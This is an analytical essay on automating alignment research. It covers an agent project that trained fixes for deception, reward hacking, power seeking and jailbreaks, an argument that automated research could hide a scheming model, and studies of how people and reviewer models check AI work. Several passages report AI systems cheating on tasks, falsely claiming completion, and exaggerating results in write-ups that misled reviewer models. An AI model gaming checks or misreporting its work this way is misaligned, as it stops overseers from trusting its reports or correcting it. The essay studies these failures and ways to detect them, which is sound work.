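Comparing a mini-paper with code can't catch a wrong citation. The best mini-paper on deception cites a paper on consistency training as "Chua & Evans (2025)", but a human researcher's proposal in the same appendix gives the same identifier for a 2024 paper by Chua and colleagues with a different title. The identifier encodes March 2024, so the agent's citation appears to be wrong. The mistake doesn't affect the training method, but it got through the review and into the published paper.

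Chen and colleagues also rely on the mini-papers for much of what they say about the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. For example, they took the training set sizes from the mini-papers, and they acknowledge that the code may have loaded a different amount of data.

### What the agents achieved

The table shows how far the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark, it closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 10% on another gets 30%, and a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero.

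| Misbehaviour | Gap closed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Violating privacy | 57% | Cases under a different regulation |
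| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen text adventures |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises over several turns |

The agents never saw the ten held-out tests, and the highest-scoring method still beat the untrained model on all of them. Chen and colleagues also tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an auditing tool in which a model generates scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The trained models did better in almost every comparison. Petri provides the more independent evidence, because the researchers had used the held-out tests to select these methods. They confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods and excluded those methods from the results.

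Anthropic's announcement overstates the result when it says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the project's capability check because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, because the humans had one attempt and saw no results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison and that researchers at leading laboratories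 might have done better.

The announcement makes the difference look larger by reporting that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%. These figures seem to be averages over several runs and ideas, because the paper's charts show a human idea that closed more than half of that gap.

### When most agents choose the same method

Of the 216 methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation.

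Agents may converge on a method because it works. On two of the ten problems, they switched to another kind of training when it gave better scores. But the agents were copies of one model and shared a survey and a forum, so 200 similar mini-papers are not 200 independent judgements that the method is right. If the survey had misdescribed the usual method, most of the agents could have repeated the mistake. Even when the team gave five agents five different human proposals for resisting jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

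Even the summary of why the agents converged is slightly imprecise. Chen and colleagues say that the sycophancy methods followed Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper in training models on their own answers. But the best mini-paper on deception describes Wei and colleagues as using templated synthetic prompts, and presents training on the model's own answers as a departure from their method. A reader who saw only one of these descriptions could misunderstand what the 2023 paper did.

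### Why a good score doesn't confirm the explanation

The best deception method uses matched pairs of training examples. In one example of each pair, the prompt contains a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model learns to correct it. In the other, the statement is true and the model learns to accept it. According to the mini-paper, this forces the model to respond to whether the statement is true, because nothing else in the prompts differs.

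The method closed 82% of the gap, but its training data contained five kinds of example besides the matched pairs. Some taught the model to give its usual answer even when the user pressed for a different one. The best human proposal used the same idea without exactly matched pairs and closed more than half the gap, so the matched pairs may have contributed only a little.

Removing the pairs and training again would test this, but Chen and colleagues report no such experiment. They still describe the pairs as "forcing the edit to route on truth" when they compare the two proposals. The agent wrote this explanation before the method had been run, and the paper presents it as fact.

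The parts that set the winning method apart may not make the model safer outside the benchmarks. In a Petri audit where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winning method 5.7, and a method near the middle of the deception leaderboard 5.4.

The reason a method works matters most when someone decides where to use it next. A model could score 82% because it learned to respond to truth, or because it only learned to correct short factual statements in a familiar format. The method might also help the model reject false claims in a long report if the first explanation is right, but those claims might get through if the second is.

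Two other results from the project show how a score can mislead:

- On a larger model, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version got 48.0 and the best accepted one got 21.6. The team rejected the higher-scoring version because it refused more harmless requests. They could do so only because they had expected this problem and measured it.
- When agents optimised a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, their winner closed 70.9% of the gap on it and 69.4% on the held-out test. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. With only the held-out test, the team might have concluded that the method worked generally.

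Chen and colleagues tested one explanation more directly by restricting what the sycophancy agents could use. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, whatever data the agents chose. The figure rose to 18.7% when the team also allowed a KL term that trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. This is fairly good evidence that the training objective mattered more than the data, although it comes from one run per condition on one small model.

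### The argument that automated alignment is harder than it looks

The project had benchmarks to optimise, but much alignment research has none. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

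In one imagined scenario, agents help develop and assess their own successors. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system isn't scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Chen and colleagues have tried an early version of the development part, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8.

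The argument starts from hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use indirect measures, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the system's general behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole fields have misjudged evidence before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, without good evidence for it.

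Training on human approval then affects which errors remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognise 80. If training removes 75 of the recognisable errors but only two of the others, 23 errors remain, and reviewers would miss 18 of them. The research has improved a great deal, but someone who finds an error in it now has less reason to think review will find the rest.

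Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. More advanced agents might also rely on concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

Another premise is that the evidence is correlated. Agents with the same weights and training data may share mistakes, their human reviewers may share biases, and their studies may share assumptions. Human research has some of these problems too, but agents can produce many more papers, which makes these correlations harder to trace.

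Finally, feedback is weak in alignment research. In most sciences, later results expose mistakes. But if an overall safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error, and the damage could be irreversible.

The lack of safe feedback seems to be the strongest of these premises, because it follows from the subject of the research. The claim that agents' errors will be harder to find than human ones has less direct support. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of cases. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they don't compare detection rates for errors by agents and by people.

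### From one wrong explanation to a safety assessment

The deception method can show how the parts of this argument fit together. Suppose its explanation is wrong and the trained model has only learned to correct short factual statements. The mistake could reach a safety assessment like this (the steps are invented):

1. An agent writes that the method makes a model report what it believes. The reviewer model approves the mini-paper because the code builds the examples as described.
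2. The benchmark scores improve, and the agent adds the method and its explanation to the shared survey.
3. Another team uses the method on a much more capable model. Relying on the explanation, the team treats the model's answers about its own goals as honest.
4. Agents carry out ten studies that depend on those answers, and none finds any sign of scheming.
5. The overall safety assessment counts the studies as ten separate pieces of evidence and concludes that the risk is tiny.

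The benchmark scores are correct, and each study may report its results accurately. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in which ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

To see how large the error could be, suppose the developers initially put the chance that the new model is scheming at 20%, and that a model that isn't scheming passes every study. If the explanation is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each study. There is a 10% chance that the explanation is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every study.

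| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are treated as independent | Chance of scheming with the shared explanation taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten studies, the assessment is too optimistic by a factor of about 100. Another 90 studies of the same kind would hardly change the true risk. Testing the explanation would help much more. If an experiment reduced the chance that the explanation is wrong from 10% to 1%, ten studies would bring the risk down to about 0.3%.

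Real assessments are harder because nobody knows these numbers or all the assumptions that the studies share. Selecting a few key papers makes the connections easier to trace, but the developers then have to trust whoever selects them. Bowkis and colleagues note that an agent could also make the selection.

### Write-ups that convinced reviewer models

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes his own experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He found that on difficult tasks that were hard to check, these models often exaggerated what they had done and played down the problems.

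Their write-ups sometimes convinced other models too. Greenblatt often had a separate instance review the work, which helped, but reviewers still tended to overstate how much the first model had achieved. Occasionally a write-up misled a reviewer even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for exactly the kind of problem the write-up contained.

Greenblatt once asked a model to merge several approaches to a task and describe how they differed. One approach had got its good results by cheating, but the model's description didn't make this clear, and Greenblatt wasted time having it refine the combined version. When asked directly, the model immediately acknowledged the cheating. In another case, a model showed Greenblatt samples from a dataset it had built without mentioning a serious flaw, then identified the flaw as soon as it was asked whether there were any issues.

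Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when its agents had already gone through regular reviews. The agents may have learned what satisfies a reviewer, which would be a small-scale version of the pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Anthropic's project could have the same problem, since a reviewer model had to approve each method before the agents could test it.

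These are one person's observations, and Greenblatt didn't measure how often the problems occurred in ordinary use. According to the post, they probably come up more in Greenblatt's work, which often involves very difficult tasks and agents that run for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be much reduced on comparable tasks within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree. Anthropic's project used Opus 4.8, a later model, so the post is not direct evidence about the project's mini-papers.

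### Replies from those who favour automation

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and reply that their own project is comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." This answers part of the argument well. A badly reasoned mini-paper can't raise a score on its own, and the held-out tests found nothing that would undermine the main result.

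But people still chose the benchmarks, and models graded some of the answers. The benchmarks also can't show why a fix works. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. In a post about an earlier project on automated research, Anthropic wrote that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Deciding whether an evaluation measures the right thing is one of the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

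Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a broader case for automation. Carlsmith expects that making very powerful AI safe will take a huge amount of work, perhaps in a short time, and that human researchers will be too few and too slow to do it all. If agents speed up AI development but not safety research, the safety research will fall behind.

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it:

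- "Number-go-up" research aims to improve a clear measure, such as a benchmark score.
- Normal science asks whether an explanation fits the data and makes new predictions that experiments can test.
- Conceptual research, such as much of philosophy, offers few experiments or proofs, so people mostly have to think about whether it is right.

On this division, Anthropic's agents did number-go-up research, and their explanations belong to normal science. An overall safety assessment also needs some conceptual research, for example to decide whether honesty tests on today's models are evidence about a much more capable one. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the empirical work and proposes using it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual research. He warns that the plan could fail because people can't evaluate the research, agents are scheming, or developers don't provide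 enough time and money.

One objection to Carlsmith is that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. Suppose two experiments on how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal give about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating them may give the same numbers. The conflict disappears only when someone realises that one experiment measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, not reabsorption. Carlsmith answers that experiments can test this idea once someone has it. That is true, but an agent's report that it found no such confusion is much harder to check than a report that it found one.

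### Objections to Bowkis and colleagues

Some readers of the paper think it exaggerates the danger of false confidence. They argue that people who know AI-written research is unreliable will give it less weight, so the main problem will be that people learn very little from a huge volume of research.

This may well happen, but giving each study less weight doesn't solve the problem of correlation. In the example above, each study halves the odds of scheming. If cautious developers divided the odds by only 1.2 per study, ten studies would leave them with an estimate of 3.9%, which is above the true 2.5%. But after 100 studies, their estimate would be about one in 330 million, while the true figure would still be 2.4%. They would also have to limit how much all the studies together could lower their estimate.

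Another objection is that less of the work is hard to supervise than the paper implies. Engineers who test physical systems such as vehicles can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests covered and turn each failure into a routine check. Doing something similar in alignment research would make gaps in testing easier to see, though it wouldn't show whether the tests are relevant to scheming or how much their results depend on each other.

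Others object that the paper considers only a narrow form of automation, in which agents test the next model. They hope that agents will develop a new theory of alignment, which might make such tests less important. But people would still have to judge whether the theory was right, which could be even harder than checking the tests.

Another objection is that the paper isn't pessimistic enough, because better methods for combining evidence can't correct a bad choice of what to study. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts who priced bundles of mortgages estimated how likely the loans were to default together, using data from a period when house prices had only risen. They could have tested their models on held-out data from the same years and found nothing wrong.

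## Which safeguards catch which errors

No single check would have caught all the errors described so far. A calculation with two outcomes exposes the mistake about GRPO's KL penalty, but comparing the published pseudocode with the code doesn't, because the two agree. For the layer with the undocumented sigmoid, the published formula makes sense on its own, and only the code shows the extra step.

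Looking up the references would have exposed most of the invented citations in accepted papers. Searching the paper would have corrected the acronym in the answer about helicopter noise, but not its physics. Only another training run could show whether the matched pairs in Anthropic's deception method made it work.

The table compares seven safeguards. The costs are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Errors it catches | Errors it leaves | Cost | Evidence |
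|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cited passage | Invented sources, misquotations, omitted conditions | Mistakes in the source, reasons the source doesn't give | Minutes | Moderate: a trial of source links with 308 people, on general questions |
| Do a toy calculation | Wrong formulas, signs and gradients | Effects that appear only in large models or long training | Minutes to hours | Conclusive where the mathematics applies, but no trial of how often researchers use it well |
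| Compare the description with the code | Missing steps, different losses or settings | Mistakes that the description and the code share | Hours by hand, less with a model | Good: the best system found 80% of known discrepancies |
| Use a list of error types | Errors that readers could find but don't look for, such as false citation details | Errors that take knowledge the reader lacks | Minutes per answer | Weak: ten scientists and no control group |
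| Answer before seeing the model's answer | Mistakes the reader would have avoided alone | Mistakes on topics where the reader has no view | Minutes, and some annoyance | Moderate: one experiment with 199 people, and less encouraging later results |
| Ask a second model | Misreadings, many coding errors | Mistakes that both models learned | Little money, but time spent on false alarms | Good for code, thin for explanations |
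| Have the model abstain or state its uncertainty | Guesses about obscure facts | Confident mistakes | Some correct answers | Mixed |

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think before they accept a machine's advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

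Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the same information. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

| Condition | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
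| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the designs must also have made people reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient for about 67% of meals with the forcing designs, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately.

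Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A researcher may therefore find this safeguard irritating even when it is working.

Later results suggest that answering before seeing the model's answer gives limited protection. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants estimated the probability of each answer before they saw the model's answer, and on average their estimates still moved towards it when it was wrong. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the first estimate, so they can't show how much it helped.

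Two experiments tested additions to the model's answers. In the first, half of the 192 participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right more often when the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better. In the second, 106 people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. The list didn't help. People who got it scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. Ten people who searched the web without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 of the others.

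When a language model explains a training method, asking it for the best case for each of two rival explanations seems better than asking it how to check its own explanation.

### Explanations and links that make checking easier

Explanations often make people trust wrong answers more, but this depends on how hard the explanation is to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

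Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. The line measurably reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), not in small or medium ones. In the largest mazes, following the line was much easier than finding the exit alone, which was very hard.

Writing out the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. By contrast, when Vasconcelos and colleagues showed 15 people a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of them followed a wrong suggestion.

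People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, but bonuses had no clear effect in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues or in the study of emissions tables. Perhaps the results differ because people know how to check a maze but may not know how to check a claim about contract law.

Most explanations of training methods are more like the written directions than the highlighted route, but a researcher can ask for something easier to check, such as a numerical example, the line of code that computes the loss, or a quotation with its page number. Nobody in these experiments used a language model, so this advice is an extrapolation.

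Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of links to sources. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions, mostly on general knowledge, with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
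|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong.)

Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation, and by about 6 points when there was one. The effect might have been larger if more people had used the sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked ended up right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Most of their final answers were still wrong even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and a link helps only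 if the reader finds the passage that settles the question.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, and with the other wrong answers that had explanations 83.3% of the time. Checking whether an explanation's numbers are consistent is therefore a quick first step, but it misses the many wrong explanations that don't contradict themselves.

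### Stated uncertainty and abstaining

Warnings about uncertainty have a mixed record. In one version of the meal experiment, the AI's suggestion came with a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure, but this didn't work significantly better than an explanation alone. Kim and colleagues reviewed more recent tests with language models, in which researchers highlighted doubtful passages or added phrases expressing doubt. They reported that some types of warning helped and others didn't.

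Abstaining prevents some wrong answers, but it also withholds some right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it had declined the 25 it was least sure of, and 12 of those answers were wrong, it would have given 67 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The share of its answers that are wrong would fall from 20% to about 11%, but the researcher would lose 13 right answers. That is worthwhile when the question is about an obscure hyperparameter, because the researcher can look the value up.

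Abstaining does little about mistakes that a model has learned from many pages, since the model may be confident in them. Abstaining also helps only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item in the test by Ebadian and colleagues, so asking it to decline doubtful items would probably have changed little.

### Asking a second model

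Reviewer models, like people, can rely too much on the information they are given. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ code and gave them notes about each function. Some notes contained a false assurance, such as that line 12 checks a number before the program uses it, and others contained a false alarm that a check was missing.

False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and they sometimes improved it. When a model is told that a check is missing, it often looks for the check and finds it, whereas an assurance can lead it to stop looking.

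The models could often identify a false assurance when asked to check it. During ordinary reviews, DeepSeek's chat model disputed about 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim separately, it refuted 76%. They then built a two-step review in which one call checks every claim against the code and another receives the results before giving a verdict. On new code with false assurances, this raised the chat model's accuracy from 54% to 66%. A Qwen model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

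Telling the reviewer to treat the assurances as unverified was less dependable. It raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the code that Liu and Gao used to choose the instruction, but only from 38% to 45% on new code. Having the model give its own verdict before it saw the notes added about 5 points.

To check an explanation of a training method, a researcher could list its claims, have a model compare each one with the paper and code in a fresh session, and only then ask for an overall verdict. Reviewers tend to accept assurances like "K3 is unbiased, so the penalty works as intended."

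A second model also misses many errors when nobody misleads it. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a model from one company reviewed short programs written by a model from another. The faulty programs had all passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, so these were the harder errors. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

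This study doesn't settle whether a reviewer should come from a different company, though the advice is plausible. A stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs blocked far fewer faulty programs, but also far fewer correct ones. When Dong counted minor comments as well as serious objections, the stronger model caught more faults and raised more false alarms.

The wording of the request also matters. In a test on scientific code, the reviewer saw one step of a larger program and often objected that the step didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task to focus on that step, the reviewer flagged 36.0% of correct code, down from 68.7%, but it also caught less of the faulty code, 72.8% instead of 87.7%.

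There is less evidence on how well models check research reports. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, notes that its authors knew of no study that had tested such verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels. *ReproBridge* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test for attempts to reproduce published results. On 818 outcomes that two people had also checked, OpenAI's Codex flagged 79.5% of the invalid ones and Claude flagged 61.5%. More than 85% of each model's flags were correct.

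### How many errors remain after two checks

Suppose a researcher reads 200 claims in a set of explanations, and 5% of them are wrong. That makes ten errors. If the researcher catches half, five remain. The value of a second check depends on which errors it catches. Each of these second checks would catch five of the ten errors if used alone:

| Second check | New errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
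| Independent of the researcher | 2.5 on average | 2.5 on average |
| Catches four that the researcher caught and one other | 1 | 4 |
| Misses the same errors as the researcher | 0 | 5 |

A team needs to know how many errors a check catches that its other checks miss, and it can't learn this from the check's detection rate alone.

Dong's results include both overlapping and nearly independent checks. The eight readings by the same model together caught 30.0% of the faulty programs, because the model kept missing many of the same faults. If the readings had been independent, with each equally likely to catch any fault, they would have caught about 60%.

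In a separate test, Dong planted faults in 140 datasets. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, and a model flagged 65. The two checks missed 28 of the same faults, close to the number expected if their mistakes were independent (about 26). A program that applies fixed rules and a model that reads freely seem to fail in different ways.

In a third test, a program that traced reported numbers back to their sources flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared everywhere. The model flagged 23 of those 25. Comparing a description with code also misses errors that appear in both, so reviewers in Anthropic's project could have approved a mini-paper whose code faithfully implemented a mistaken idea.

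False alarms also make a second check less useful. If a reviewer model caught 30% of the five remaining errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the 190 correct claims, the researcher would get about 30 false alarms for every one or two real errors. A researcher tired of false alarms may start to ignore all the warnings, including the correct ones. It would be better to use this check only on the few claims that matter most.

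### Measuring a team's detection rate with planted errors

The assumption that a reader catches half of the errors is invented, and few teams know their real rate. A team can measure it by planting errors in explanations and counting how many its members notice:

1. Someone who won't take part collects 80 explanations that the team has already checked carefully.
2. This person changes one claim in 40 of them. The changes cover several kinds of error, such as false statements, omitted conditions and wrong reasons. The other 40 stay as they are, to measure false alarms.
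3. An expert confirms that each planted error is really wrong and would matter to an experiment.
4. The organiser mixes the explanations into ordinary work over several weeks. Team members know that tests will happen, but not which explanations are tests.
5. The organiser records what each person flags, and reveals every planted error before anyone can rely on it.

If the team catches 20 of the 40 errors, its detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. The rates for each kind of error are much less certain. If the team catches two of eight wrong reasons, the interval is about 7% to 59%.

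The team can use its detection rate on planted errors to estimate how many real errors it misses. If it catches 50% of the planted errors and flags four real errors in 200 claims, there were probably about eight real errors, so about four remain. Giving the same planted errors to a reviewer model shows how much the two checks overlap. If the model catches only two of the 20 planted errors that people missed, it adds little to their review, even if its overall score is high.

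The unchanged explanations need checking too. Dong read the model's flags on supposedly clean reports and data and found that some identified real defects Dong had introduced by accident. Without this check, those correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. GPT-5 found a much larger share of the synthetic discrepancies between papers and code than of the real ones, although it had written the synthetic ones itself. It would be better to plant errors that the team has made in the past. People who know a test is under way may also read more carefully than usual, so the measured detection rate is probably too high.

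### The proposal to test alignment researchers

The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes an experiment of this kind for the field as a whole. AI safety researchers would receive faulty research outputs, or a faulty model, without being told about the flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, it would be unreasonable to expect them to catch subtle ones in the work of more capable systems.

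The post's author now thinks that the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar approach might. The post doesn't list the reasons. One likely difficulty is that alignment researchers are specialists, so an error that one can easily spot may be impossible for another to notice. Another is that a test with realistic tasks would take many hours from people who are in short supply. The author isn't currently working on the experiment and names a study by Marks and colleagues as the closest attempt. In that study, several teams investigated a model that someone had tampered with. The study tested methods for examining a model's inner workings more than the ability to judge research.

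The closest later trial is in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that carries out research and records every step. A separate audit agent can search that record, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis. The team planted errors in a paper the system had written and asked eight machine learning researchers to review it. Some had only the paper and the code, while others could also use the audit agent.

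Reviewers with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors, and the proportion of their findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high. With so few people, one unusually good or bad reviewer could change these multiples a lot. The multiples also don't show the detection rate, since nine times a very low rate may still be low.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reviewers. Working alone on planted errors, an audit agent scored 96.5% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, so reviewers may mainly have passed on what the agent told them. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that they could catch an error the agent missed. No published trial seems to have given alignment researchers wrong explanations of training methods and counted how many they noticed.

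### How much checking an explanation needs

Many explanations need only a quick check. A researcher who wants to know roughly what a paper is about, or which of three papers to read first, loses little if the answer is slightly wrong. Advice that fails visibly, such as a command that either runs or produces an error message, also needs little checking.

An explanation needs an independent check when an experiment depends on it and the results could look normal even if the explanation is wrong. This applies to any claim about the quantity the experiment will vary. In the example with 200 claims, about 2.6% of the claims the researcher accepts are wrong. If a wrong claim would waste 20 working days and a toy calculation would catch 80% of such errors, the calculation saves an average of about 0.4 days, or three hours, per claim. A 30-minute calculation is therefore worth doing, but repeating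 a week-long training run for every claim is not.

The right check depends on the claim. Researchers can check a formula by calculation or by testing the actual loss function, and they can check a statement about how a study was done against the paper and the code. To check a claim about why a method works, they need an experiment in which rival explanations predict different results. Asking another model can help them find these explanations, but a matching answer shouldn't replace the experiment.

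Safety claims need more checking, because a mistake could do far more harm than wasting time and may go unnoticed until a system is in use. Someone who hasn't seen the model's explanation should work out the key claims again from the paper, the code and new experiments. The team should also list every study that relies on the same explanation, since Bowkis and colleagues warn that such studies can all be wrong together.

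People may use an explanation for a new purpose after someone has checked it. A summary that a researcher skimmed for background may end up in a shared survey, then in an experiment, and then in a safety assessment. A short note beside each explanation can help later readers notice when a new use needs more checking: "Checked against the paper, not against the code. Nobody has tested the reason it gives."
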